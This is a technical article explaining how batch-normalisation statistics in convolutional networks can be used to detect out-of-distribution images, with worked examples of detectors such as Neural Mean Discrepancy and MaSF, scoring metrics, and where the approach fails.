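# Batch-normalisation statistics as out-of-distribution signals in convolutional networks, and where they fail

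## What batch normalisation stores, and what counts as out of distribution

A convolutional neural network classifies images by passing them through a stack of learned filters. It assigns one of its classes even to an image unlike anything in its training data, possibly with high confidence, as Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. Out-of-distribution detection tries to catch such inputs before anyone relies on the answer. Some detectors use numbers already stored in the network. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation, a step that speeds up training and stores a mean and a variance for each filter, computed from the training images. A detector can compare a new image with these numbers using very little computation.

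How far that comparison can go depends on what the numbers record, and on which kind of unusual image one hopes to catch.

### Channels and pre-activations

A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters, each a block of weights, often three positions high and three wide. The layer places a filter over one patch of its input, multiplies each value in the patch by the corresponding weight, and writes the sum of the products into an output grid. It then shifts the filter by one position and repeats this. The weights stay the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image.

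Each filter produces a grid of values called a channel, or feature map. A first layer with 64 filters turns a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels into 64 channels of 1,024 values each, provided the layer pads the image at its borders. Each filter in the next layer combines patches from all 64 channels to produce a new channel. A filter's raw outputs are sums called pre-activations. Batch normalisation is normally applied to these sums before a nonlinearity, which usually replaces negative values with zero.

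### The formula and the running average

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the method to speed up training. While a network learns, each layer's inputs keep drifting because the layers before it are changing too, and the two authors wanted to hold those inputs steady. With batch normalisation and a few accompanying changes to the training recipe, their image classifier reached its old accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps. (Whether steadier inputs are the real reason for the gain does not matter for detection.)

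Take one channel, and a training batch of $m$ images in which that channel is a grid of $p$ by $q$ values. The layer collects all $m' = m \cdot p \cdot q$ pre-activations $x_1, \dots, x_{m'}$ and computes

$$\mu_B = \frac{1}{m'}\sum_{i=1}^{m'} x_i, \qquad \sigma_B^2 = \frac{1}{m'}\sum_{i=1}^{m'} (x_i - \mu_B)^2,$$

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\hat{x}_i + \beta .$$

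The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The scale $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$ are learned weights, one pair per channel, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) stresses that they let the network undo the normalisation where that helps. Batch normalisation averages each channel separately over all images in the batch and all positions in the grid, regardless of class. For 128 images and a 32 by 32 grid, each mean is taken over 131,072 values.

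In training mode, then, the output for one image depends on whichever other images happen to share its batch. Nobody wants that from a finished classifier. So the layer also keeps a running average of the batch statistics, which Dong, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write as

$$\bar\mu \leftarrow \lambda\bar\mu + (1-\lambda)\mu_B, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 \leftarrow \lambda\bar\sigma^2 + (1-\lambda)\sigma_B^2 .$$

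They give 0.99 as a typical $\lambda$, though libraries differ in their defaults. If the stored mean is 0.50 and the next batch has a mean of 0.70, the stored mean moves to 0.502. Each update reduces the weight of earlier batches. With 50,000 training images in batches of 128, one pass through the data takes 391 updates, and the last pass carries about 98% of the weight. This helps because the filters change during training, so a mean from an early pass would not describe the final network. Ioffe and Szegedy also describe a tidier procedure, which is to freeze the trained network, run a number of training batches through it and average their statistics.

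In test mode, the layer uses the stored statistics $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\sigma^2$ instead of the batch statistics. Normalisation is then a fixed linear operation on each value, so an image's output doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

Detectors depend on the switch to stored statistics at test time because it preserves deviations that training mode would remove. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 0 and a stored variance of 4, and a batch of unusual images has a mean pre-activation of 3 in that channel. In training mode, the layer would subtract the batch mean of 3, so the channel's normalised mean would be 0. In test mode, it subtracts the stored mean of 0 and divides by the stored standard deviation of 2, so the normalised mean is 1.5, which is 1.5 training standard deviations from the centre.

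### What the two numbers leave out

Batch normalisation stores only a small summary of what a network computes on its training images. ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, has 4,800 normalised channels in its standard form, so it stores 9,600 statistics, two per channel, whatever the size of the training set.

The stored mean and variance do not retain class information. For example, a channel that outputs +1 on every cat and −1 on every dog, with equal numbers of each, has a stored mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A channel that outputs +1 or −1 with equal probability, regardless of class, has the same stored values, even though only the first channel distinguishes cats from dogs.

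The stored statistics also discard position. A channel that is high over the sky in the upper half of an image and low over the ground has the same statistics as one with the halves swapped. Pooling over positions also mixes two sources of variation, since the stored variance is the sum of the average variance within an image and the variance of the image averages. Suppose one channel is +1 everywhere in half of the images and −1 everywhere in the other half, while a second channel is +1 at half of the positions in every image and −1 at the rest. Both have a stored mean of 0 and a stored variance of 1. The average over a single normal image is always one standard deviation from the stored mean in the first channel, and always equal to it in the second. A detector that works on one image at a time needs the spread of these image averages, which the stored variance does not provide.

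A mean and a variance also determine very little about the shape of a distribution. A channel that equals −1/3 at nine tenths of the positions and 3 at the rest has mean 0 and variance 1, as do the channels above and a standard normal distribution. Ioffe and Szegedy normalise before the nonlinearity partly because pre-activations are more likely to have a symmetric, roughly Gaussian distribution, which a mean and a variance describe well. They expected this of typical networks, but the method does not enforce it.

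Finally, the stored statistics omit correlations between channels, so two channels that rise and fall together can have the same means and variances as two that move in opposite directions. Ioffe and Szegedy left this out on purpose. Removing correlations would have required each layer's full covariance matrix and its inverse square root, which takes a lot of computation, and a batch usually has too few examples to estimate such a matrix properly. For a layer of 64 channels, the matrix contains 2,016 covariances that the 128 stored statistics do not determine. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) still lists the missing correlations among the limits of the approach.

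Networks without batch normalisation do not store these statistics. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes batch normalisation as mainly a feature of convolutional networks, and recent ones such as the object detector *YOLOv12* (2025) still use it. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, use layer normalisation instead. Layer normalisation computes a new mean and variance across the channels of each patch and keeps no statistics from training. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, also uses layer normalisation, so not every convolutional network stores these statistics.

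### Which inputs are out of distribution

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that earlier work had not formally defined the term. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors, they proposed a strict definition that requires nearly all of the new distribution's probability to lie in regions where the training distribution has almost none. Their example is a photograph of a car given to an animal classifier.

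*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) gives the usual division of distribution shifts into covariate and semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images $P(x)$ changes but the right label for a given image, $P(y \mid x)$, does not. The classes are the same, but the images look different, for example because of blur or noise. Under semantic shift, the test images belong to classes absent from the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes and gives everyday examples of each. Showing a vision system a bicycle for the first time is semantic shift, and using a system at night when it was trained only on daylight images is covariate shift.

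Researchers disagree on whether a detector should flag covariate shift alone. Zhang and colleagues hold that a classifier ought to recognise a blurry dog as a dog, and that a detector which rejects the image has made a mistake. But for someone running a camera whose lens has fogged over, rejecting blurry images may be the detector's purpose. Blur can change batch-normalisation statistics even when no new class has appeared, so a detector that uses them can score better or worse depending on how a benchmark counts such images.

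Benchmarks also sort their test sets into near and far. A near shift leaves low-level image statistics (brightness, contrast, the amount of fine texture) almost unchanged, while a far shift alters them strongly. *COOkeD* (2025) describes near test sets as having only semantic shift (new classes) and far ones as adding a marked covariate shift (a change in how the images look).

*Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the sizes of the three image datasets that supply the standard examples. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, image size and split, but has 100 classes of 600 images each. SVHN has about 600,000 pictures of house numbers from Google Street View, including 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing.

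For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is a near shift. Both datasets show everyday objects, and Dong and colleagues add that they were drawn from the same larger pool of images. SVHN is a far shift because its house numbers differ from photographs of animals and vehicles in both meaning and low-level statistics. The distinction between near and far is less clear for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes. Zhang and colleagues could not rank its test sets by content, so they grouped them by how hard existing detectors found them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means little more than "difficult", and explaining why a test set is difficult by calling it near would be circular.

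### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input an anomaly score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Papers often report two measures of a detector's quality. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The detection rate at 5% false alarms is the share of OOD inputs flagged when the threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of in-distribution inputs.

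Suppose twenty in-distribution images have the scores 1 to 20, and five OOD images score 8.5, 15.5, 19.5, 22 and 25. The OOD images outscore 8, 15, 19, 20 and 20 of the in-distribution images respectively, so 82 of the 100 possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 82%. A threshold just above 19 flags one in-distribution image in twenty, the permitted 5%, and catches three of the five OOD images, a detection rate of 60%. If all five OOD images scored 16.5 instead, the AUROC would barely change, at 80%, but the detection rate would drop to zero. For someone who has to act on individual alarms, the detection rate is the better figure to check first.

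Papers report the detection rate under several names, and one of them, FPR95, is ambiguous. Dong and colleagues use TNR95, the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate, where "positive" means in-distribution. Many others report FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. If in-distribution counts as positive, FPR95 is the share of OOD images missed, which is 40% in the first example above. Zhang and colleagues count OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of normal images flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the OOD images. The same example has only five OOD images, so the threshold must catch all of them, including the one that scores 8.5, and it then flags twelve of the twenty normal images, or 60%. Only the first version of FPR95 can be converted into a detection rate at 5% false alarms.

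AUROC does not have this problem, so it can be used to compare near and far shift across papers. The two detectors discussed here do not use batch-normalisation statistics, so their results are a fair gauge of the tasks themselves. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes results for an older detector that measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes. When trained on CIFAR-10, it has an AUROC of 91.18% against SVHN (far shift) and 83.59% against CIFAR-100 (near shift). *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports 99.97% against SVHN and 91.81% against CIFAR-100 for a newer detector, built on a model that learned from images paired with captions. Given one in-distribution and one out-of-distribution input, the older detector ranks them in the wrong order about twice as often on the near shift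 as on the far one. For the newer detector the ratio is roughly 270 to one, because it makes almost no errors on the far shift but still makes them on the near shift.

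## How a detector is built from the stored statistics

A detector based on batch normalisation has to reduce thousands of channels to one anomaly score. It runs the image through the trained network once, in test mode, and summarises each channel's grid by one or two numbers, usually including the mean over positions. It compares these with the stored statistics, combines the results across the channels of each layer and then across layers, and checks the resulting score against a threshold. Published detectors differ at every step, and several replace the stored statistics with other measurements of the training data.

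Before the detectors described below, Quintanilha and colleagues proposed features derived from batch normalisation in *Detecting out-of-distribution samples using low-order deep features statistics* (2018). According to Begon and Geurts, in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, Quintanilha's group used these features in two kinds of detector, one trained only on normal images and the other on labelled normal and OOD images.

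### Comparing one channel with its stored statistics

For one channel, let $m$ and $s^2$ be the mean and variance over the positions of the new image, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the stored mean and variance. Three natural scores are the absolute difference of means $a$, the squared standardised difference $q$, and the divergence $d$:

$$a = |m-\mu|, \qquad q = \frac{(m-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad d = \log\frac{\sigma}{s} + \frac{s^2+(m-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac12 .$$

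The last is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Gaussians with these means and variances. It measures how much one distribution differs from the other, and is zero only if both the means and the variances agree.

Suppose the stored mean is 1 and the stored standard deviation is 2, and a new image has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in this channel. Then $a = 1$, $q = 1/4$, and $d = \log 2 + 2/8 - 1/2 \approx 0.443$. The table adds three other images for the same channel.

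| Image | $m$ | $s$ | $a$ | $q$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifted, spread halved | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.443 |
| Mean shifted only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Spread halved only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Spread doubled only | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.807 |

The first two scores cannot detect a change that leaves the mean the same. The divergence equals $q/2$ plus a term that depends only on the ratio of the two standard deviations, so it also reflects changes in spread. It is larger for a doubled spread than for a halved one, but it grows without limit as $s$ approaches zero. A blank image can produce a constant channel, where $s = 0$, so an implementation needs a small constant to keep the logarithm finite.

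Another weakness of the absolute difference is that it depends on the scale of a filter's weights, which batch normalisation cancels out. Multiplying all of a filter's weights by 10 makes its pre-activations ten times as large, and $a$ grows by the same factor for that channel, but the network's predictions stay the same apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$. The other two scores don't change either. An average of absolute differences therefore weights channels partly by the scale their filters happened to end up with in training.

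Begon and Geurts use the squared standardised difference as an indicator they call DMS. Averaging the standardised values $(x-\mu)/\sigma$, which the layer computes anyway in test mode, over positions and squaring the result gives $q$, and DMS is the average of $q$ over all channels. The same paper defines three more indicators that read the stored statistics of every normalised layer:

- DSS compares spreads. It averages $(s/\sigma - 1)^2$ over channels, and the first image in the table scores 0.25 on this channel.
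- DMS-AOS squares each standardised value before averaging over positions, which gives roughly $q + s^2/\sigma^2$. Its average over training images is 1. The first image in the table gets 0.5, lower than a typical training image, because the reduced spread more than offsets the shifted mean.
- DSS-EXT is the share of channels whose variance would be surprising at the 10% level if all positions were independent Gaussian draws. Neighbouring positions come from overlapping patches, so they are not independent, and normal images can fail this test more often than the 10% suggests.

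The "IN-" versions of these indicators use only the mean and variance that standardise the input image's three colour channels, and don't depend on the network. The paper's other indicators use the class probabilities or the last layer's features and weights, so they are not batch-normalisation detectors.

### Why the stored variance is the wrong scale for one image

Dividing by $\sigma$ puts channels in common units, but for the mean of a single image they are the wrong units. The stored variance mixes the two sources of variation described earlier, and the law of total variance separates them:

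$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid \text{image})\big]}_{\text{within images}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{image}]\big)}_{\text{between image means}} .$$

Averaging over positions removes within-image variation from $m$, so only the variance between image means shows how far a normal image's mean usually is from $\mu$.

Suppose a channel has a stored variance of 1, with 0.9 from variation within images and 0.1 from variation between image means. The image means then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.316$, so a new image whose mean is 0.6 above the stored mean is $0.6/0.316 \approx 1.9$ standard deviations away. If image means are Gaussian, fewer than 6% of in-distribution images deviate at least that far. Using the stored standard deviation of 1 instead would make the shift only 0.6 standard deviations and put that share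 at about 55%.

If every channel had the same split, the error would be harmless, because all scores would shrink by the same factor and the threshold could be lowered to match. In real networks, the split can differ between channels. Suppose a second channel also has a stored variance of 1, but half of it is between images. The same shift of 0.6 is then an unremarkable 0.85 between-image standard deviations, but DMS still gives both channels a score of 0.36. Normal images score 0.1 on average in the first channel and 0.5 in the second, so ordinary fluctuation in the second can easily hide a real anomaly in the first.

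The stored statistics contain only the total variance, so building a detector requires normal images to measure how much of it lies within images and how much between them. If image means are roughly Gaussian, 200 images are enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 5%. A detector can also avoid estimating the split explicitly by learning a weight for each channel or by comparing each image directly with the training images.

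### Neural Mean Discrepancy: learning a weight for each channel

Dong and colleagues chose to learn the weights. Their starting point is a family of distances between probability distributions called integral probability metrics. For two distributions $Q$ and $P$, such a distance is the largest gap in average value that any function $\varphi$ from a chosen set $\mathcal{F}$ can produce:

$$\mathrm{IPM}_{\mathcal{F}}(Q,P) = \sup_{\varphi\in\mathcal{F}} \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\varphi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\varphi(x)]\Big).$$

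Searching for the best $\varphi$ takes a lot of computation, so Dong and colleagues instead use the channels of the trained classifier as the functions. For each channel they compute the signed difference $m - \mu$, and they join the results from all layers into one long vector, the Neural Mean Discrepancy. In a network without batch normalisation, one pass over the training images supplies the missing means. Skipping the search weakens the method's theoretical basis, because a function outside the network might separate two distributions even when the gap is small in every channel. A large gap in some channel is still evidence that the distributions differ.

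The simplest score based on this vector is the average of $|m-\mu|$ over all channels, which needs no further training. Dong and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, where it separated batches of four CIFAR-10 images from batches of four SVHN images with an AUROC of 99.9%. With a randomly initialised ResNet-34, the score could not reliably separate the two datasets even with batches of eight, so the filters have to be trained for the means to be informative.

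For single images, a small classifier takes the vector as input and predicts whether the image is OOD. The simpler version is a logistic regression with one weight per channel. For ResNet-34, that is about 8,000 weights, compared with about 20 million in the network itself. Training can give a large weight to a channel whose mean hardly varies between normal images, which deals with the scale problem without anyone having to measure the split. The other version is a three-layer neural network, which can also use combinations of channels. On the hardware used in the paper, it took 94 seconds to train and raised the time per image from 6.72 to 7.54 milliseconds.

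Because the logistic regression is linear, it can miss some kinds of OOD image. If the OOD examples in its training set mostly raise a certain channel, that channel may get a positive weight, and a new kind of image that lowers the channel will then get a lower OOD score than a normal image. The three-layer version can learn to flag shifts in both directions, provided its training examples include both.

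The classifier needs OOD examples, which someone deploying a detector may not have. Dong and colleagues suggest making substitutes by cutting each 32 by 32 training image into sixteen 8 by 8 blocks and shuffling them. This does not change the image's pixel mean or variance. In the first layer, a 3 by 3 filter gives the same output at 36 of the 64 positions in each block, and only the patches that cross a block's edge change. Deeper layers combine larger regions, so the shuffling affects them more. A classifier trained on such images learns to detect broken large-scale structure and artificial edges, and experiments are needed to show whether this carries over to real OOD images.

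Training on shuffled blocks carries over in part to real OOD images. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 95.4% when the classifier trained on real CIFAR-100 images and 90.1% when it trained on shuffled blocks. The lower figure is a better guide to performance on an unfamiliar shift, because the higher one comes from a classifier trained on examples of the dataset it had to detect. With just 25 normal and 25 OOD training examples, the three-layer classifier overfitted slightly, and the paper recommends logistic regression when examples are that scarce.

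A variance version uses the difference of standard deviations, $s - \sigma$, in place of the difference of means. With real CIFAR-100 examples it reached 95.3%, and the two differences together reached 95.6%. On this task, at least, a trained classifier gains almost nothing from using standard deviations as well as means.

### MaSF: replacing the stored moments with p-values

*A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) treats detection as a statistical test and uses no OOD examples. The method runs the training images through the network, reduces each channel of each image to one number, and keeps each channel's full distribution of these numbers for every class, instead of using the stored mean and variance. A new image's value in a channel then receives a p-value, which is the share of training images from the predicted class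 with a value at least as extreme. If the class has 5,000 training images and 25 have a higher value, the p-value is about 0.005.

This gives each channel the right scale, because the distribution consists of one number per image, and it doesn't assume a Gaussian shape. It also restores the class information that batch normalisation discards. In the earlier example, a channel is +1 on every cat and −1 on every dog. If the network labels an image a cat but the channel is −1, the image is only one stored standard deviation from the stored mean, even though no cat in the training set has that value. However, the detector needs the training images once and has to store a distribution for each channel and class.

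A layer with 512 channels yields 512 p-values, which the detector must combine. Haroush and colleagues compare two classical rules. Fisher's statistic is $-2\sum_i \log p_i$, which grows when many p-values are moderately small. The Simes rule sorts the $k$ p-values in a layer from smallest to largest and takes

$$\min_{i}\; \frac{k}{i}\, p_{(i)},$$

which can be small because of a single extreme channel. For four channels with p-values 0.01, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, Simes gives 0.04, while Fisher's statistic corresponds to a combined p-value of about 0.12 if the channels are independent. For four channels that all have a p-value of 0.1, Simes gives 0.1 and Fisher about 0.02. So Simes is better at finding one very unusual channel, and Fisher at finding many slightly unusual ones.

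Channels are not independent, so the textbook formula for Fisher's combined p-value doesn't hold. Haroush and colleagues instead compute the combined statistic on real images too, and use the resulting distribution to find the new image's p-value. They do this after each layer, so every layer contributes one p-value however many channels it has. A plain average over channels, like DMS, gives more weight to layers with more channels. In ResNet-18, 2,560 of the 4,800 normalised channels belong to the last of the four stages and only 64 to the first layer, so the last stage gets more than half of the total weight.

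The best combination tested, MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), takes the maximum over positions in each channel, then applies Simes across the channels of a layer and Fisher across layers. Its average detection rate was 96.4% at 5% false alarms over 18 test cases, which paired two network types with various combinations of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and two other image collections. None of these cases tested CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, so the average is weak evidence about performance on the hardest near shifts. The best result using only one layer near the end of the network was 64.7%.

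They offer two explanations for why Simes works better than Fisher within a layer. Either the evidence is concentrated in a few channels, or the channels are so strongly correlated that summing their p-values, as Fisher's rule does, adds little information. Another of their experiments favours the second explanation. When they kept a random tenth of the channels in each layer, the average detection rate fell only from 96.4% to 95.2%. If a few channels held the evidence, discarding nine tenths of them should have lowered the rate much more.

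### Which number to take from each channel

Comparing means is the obvious choice because batch normalisation stores them. To test this choice, Haroush and colleagues ran every combination of their two rules with the spatial maximum and again with the spatial mean. The figures are average detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Across channels | Across layers | Spatial maximum | Spatial mean |
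|---|---|---|---|
| Simes | Fisher | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% | 89.8% |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3% | 87.9% |
| Fisher | Simes | 90.1% | 80.1% |

The maximum performs best in every row. In the best configuration, switching from the mean to the maximum reduces the share of missed OOD images from 8.9% to 3.6%.

A local anomaly can change a channel's maximum much more than its mean. Suppose a channel of 1,024 positions normally has a maximum of around 3, and an unfamiliar object raises ten positions from 0 to 8. The maximum rises from 3 to 8, but the mean rises by only $80/1024 \approx 0.08$, which is about a quarter of a standard deviation if image means vary as in the earlier example. The stored mean and variance do not determine how large the maximum of 1,024 values tends to be, so judging whether 8 is unusual requires the training images again.

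Yahiaoui and colleagues' detector, Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring, uses three numbers per channel: the minimum, the maximum, and the active fraction, which is the share of positions with a positive value. Unlike the maximum, the active fraction is sensitive to a small shift of the whole channel but not to a few high values. The ten raised positions in the example above can change it by at most one percentage point. For a Gaussian channel, it depends only on the mean divided by the standard deviation.

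The detector groups the training images of each class into clusters with similar active fractions. For CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class, this gives up to 70 clusters. For every monitored number, it records the interval between the lowest and highest values in the cluster, and these intervals form the "box". If the active fraction of a channel runs from 0.20 to 0.45 in some cluster, an image with 0.52 falls outside that interval. The anomaly score counts the intervals that the image falls outside in the best-fitting cluster of the predicted class, and a variant adds up the distances by which it falls outside them.

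The detector has to count broken limits because normal images break some too. With about 71 images in a cluster, a new image from the same group has roughly a 2 in 72 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum for any one number. If the detector monitors 1,000 numbers, a normal image will break around 28 limits on average, so a rule that rejected any image outside the box would be useless.

Yahiaoui and colleagues also tested their three numbers separately, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Against far-shift datasets, the active fraction alone had an AUROC of 95.8%, the minimum 94.3% and the maximum 93.3%. Combining all three scored lower than the active fraction alone, at 94.5%, but they prefer the combination because it performs more consistently across datasets. On CIFAR-100, it had the best far-shift result at 88.0%, while the active fraction alone did much worse on near shifts. These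 results suggest that the maximum is not always the best choice, but they don't contradict its advantage over the spatial mean, which was not tested.

A score based only on the predicted class is unreliable when the network is unsure of the class, so a second version averages the scores over all classes, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, averaging raised the far-shift AUROC from 91.8% to 95.1%.

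*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) changes the summary only at the end of the network. Classifiers usually average each channel of the last convolutional layer over positions and pass the averages to the final layer. Many OOD detectors work with these averages. DAVIS replaces them with either the maximum or $m + \gamma s$, where $\gamma$ is a constant, and passes the result to an existing detector. It doesn't compare activations with batch-normalisation statistics, so it also works with networks that store none. Its results are still relevant to detectors that use the stored statistics, because they are a further test of whether the mean discards useful information.

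Hassan and colleagues tested DAVIS on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, combining it with DICE, a detector that keeps only the most important weights of the final layer. Averaged over six far-shift datasets, DICE alone detected 69.1% of OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Using $m + \gamma s$ raised this to 86.5%, and using the maximum raised it to 89.5%. On ImageNet, the gains depend on the network. A ResNet-50 with the detector SCALE improved only from 75.2% to 77.2% with $m + \gamma s$. On Swin-B, a vision transformer, a nearest-neighbour detector improved from 30.9% to 62.8%. On ConvNeXt-B with the same nearest-neighbour detector, the maximum lowered the detection rate from 32.8% to 19.3%, while $m + \gamma s$ raised it to 60.6%.

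The paper's headline percentages are relative reductions in the share of OOD images missed, often compared with a different detector. For Swin-B, for example, the 25.09% reduction is a drop from 49.62% missed by the best earlier method to 37.17%, or about 12 percentage points.

Adding the mean and the spread into one number can also hide changes that cancel out. Hassan and colleagues use $\gamma = 3$ for CIFAR networks. If a channel normally has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the sum is $1.0 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2.5$. An image with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.7 gives the same sum, though both values have changed. The divergence $d$ would reflect both changes.

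### Setting the threshold

Setting a threshold does not require OOD images. The usual method is to score normal images that the network did not train on and choose the threshold that wrongly flags a fixed share of them.

Haroush and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for their framework. The probability of a false alarm is at most 5% if held-out images supply the distribution for the final p-value and the detector flags an image only when its p-value is at most 5% for every class. Testing only the predicted class takes less computation but weakens the bound, since the network sometimes predicts the wrong class. For a classifier with 95% accuracy, the bound becomes $0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.05$, or 9.75%. The guarantee doesn't cover the benchmark figures above, because Haroush and colleagues used only training images for those distributions, to match earlier work. They report that a version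 with held-out images gave similar detection results.

Begon and Geurts consider the harder case in which someone has the network but no images. The stored statistics are then the only record of the training data. They are enough to compute a score like DMS, but not to predict the range of scores that normal images get. Ideally, normal images would have a DMS of zero, yet for a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10, the middle half of normal test images scored between 9.4 and 11.5. (By the law of total variance, the average of $q$ over training images can't exceed 1, so these values are presumably on a different scale from the printed formula.)

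The paper suggests collecting images after deployment. If a person can label a few of them as normal or OOD, setting a threshold is straightforward. Without labels, the operator has to assume something about the OOD images, such as how common they are. An operator who expects 2% of incoming images to be OOD can set the threshold to flag 2%. But if the true share is 10%, the detector will miss at least four fifths of the OOD images, however good the score is.

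## Why large changes in image statistics are caught

Noise, blur or a new source of images changes the input pixels to the first convolution. A short calculation shows how this changes a first-layer channel's mean and variance, and why later layers don't remove the deviation.

### What the first layer sees

Write one image patch as a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of pixel values, and a filter as a vector $\mathbf{w}$ of weights with an offset $b$. The pre-activation is $z = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$. If the patches in a set of images have mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then

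$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\mu + b, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu))^2\big] = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}.$$

So the channel's mean and variance depend only on the mean and covariance of the patches, whatever the images show. Three common changes have simple effects:

- Making every pixel brighter by $\delta$ raises the mean by $\delta$ times the sum of the filter's weights and leaves the variance alone. A filter whose weights sum to zero, as in many edge detectors, doesn't respond.
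- Multiplying the contrast by $c$ (scaling every pixel's deviation from its mean) multiplies the variance by $c^2$.
- Adding independent noise of variance $\tau^2$ to every pixel adds $\tau^2\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$ to the variance, where $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights.

Take a filter that covers three pixels in a row, with weights −1, 3 and −1 and no offset. Suppose pixel values in the training images have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Nearby pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so let adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.9, and pixels two apart 0.8. The weights sum to 1, so the mean pre-activation is 0.5. The squared weights sum to 11, and the correlations between pixels reduce this by 9.2 to 1.8, so the pre-activation variance is $0.04 \times 1.8 = 0.072$.

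The table compares these training images with four altered sets. Its last three columns use the stored statistics from the training images, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The final column also assumes that pre-activations are Gaussian.

| Images | Mean | Variance | Normalised mean | Normalised standard deviation | Mean after the nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.5 | 0.072 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
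| Every pixel brighter by 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.072 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Contrast halved | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Noise added, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.182 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Pure noise, same pixel mean and variance | 0.5 | 0.440 | 0 | 2.47 | 0.99 |

Added noise raises the variance of the pixels by only 25%, from 0.04 to 0.05, but raises the variance of the pre-activations by 153%. In an ordinary photograph, the two negative weights cancel most of the positive weight's contribution, because the three pixels have similar values. Independent noise differs from pixel to pixel, so it doesn't cancel in this way. In the last row, each pixel on its own has the same mean and variance as in the training images, but the variance of the pre-activations is six times as large.

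Blur has the opposite effect. If it raises the two correlations to 0.97 and 0.94 while the pixel variance stays the same, the pre-activation variance falls from 0.072 to about 0.050.

A change also has to be large compared with the normal variation between images. Photographs differ a lot in overall brightness. If the average brightness of a normal image has a standard deviation of 0.12, about one normal image in ten is at least 0.2 brighter or darker than average, so this filter's mean wouldn't be enough to flag the second row of the table. A detector is more likely to catch a change that affects many channels at once, or a change in a quantity that varies little between normal images.

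### How the deviation reaches later layers

In test mode, batch normalisation uses the stored statistics, so all four changes pass through to the next layer.

The nonlinearity then turns changes in spread into changes in the mean. For a Gaussian value with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the average after replacing negative values with zero is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,z)] = m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right) + s\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right),$$

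where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. With $m = 0$ this is about $0.40\,s$, so a larger spread gives a larger mean. That is why all four altered sets differ from the training images in the table's last column, although only the brighter images have a different mean before the nonlinearity. A detector that compares only means would miss the noise in this first-layer channel, but it could still catch it in the second layer.

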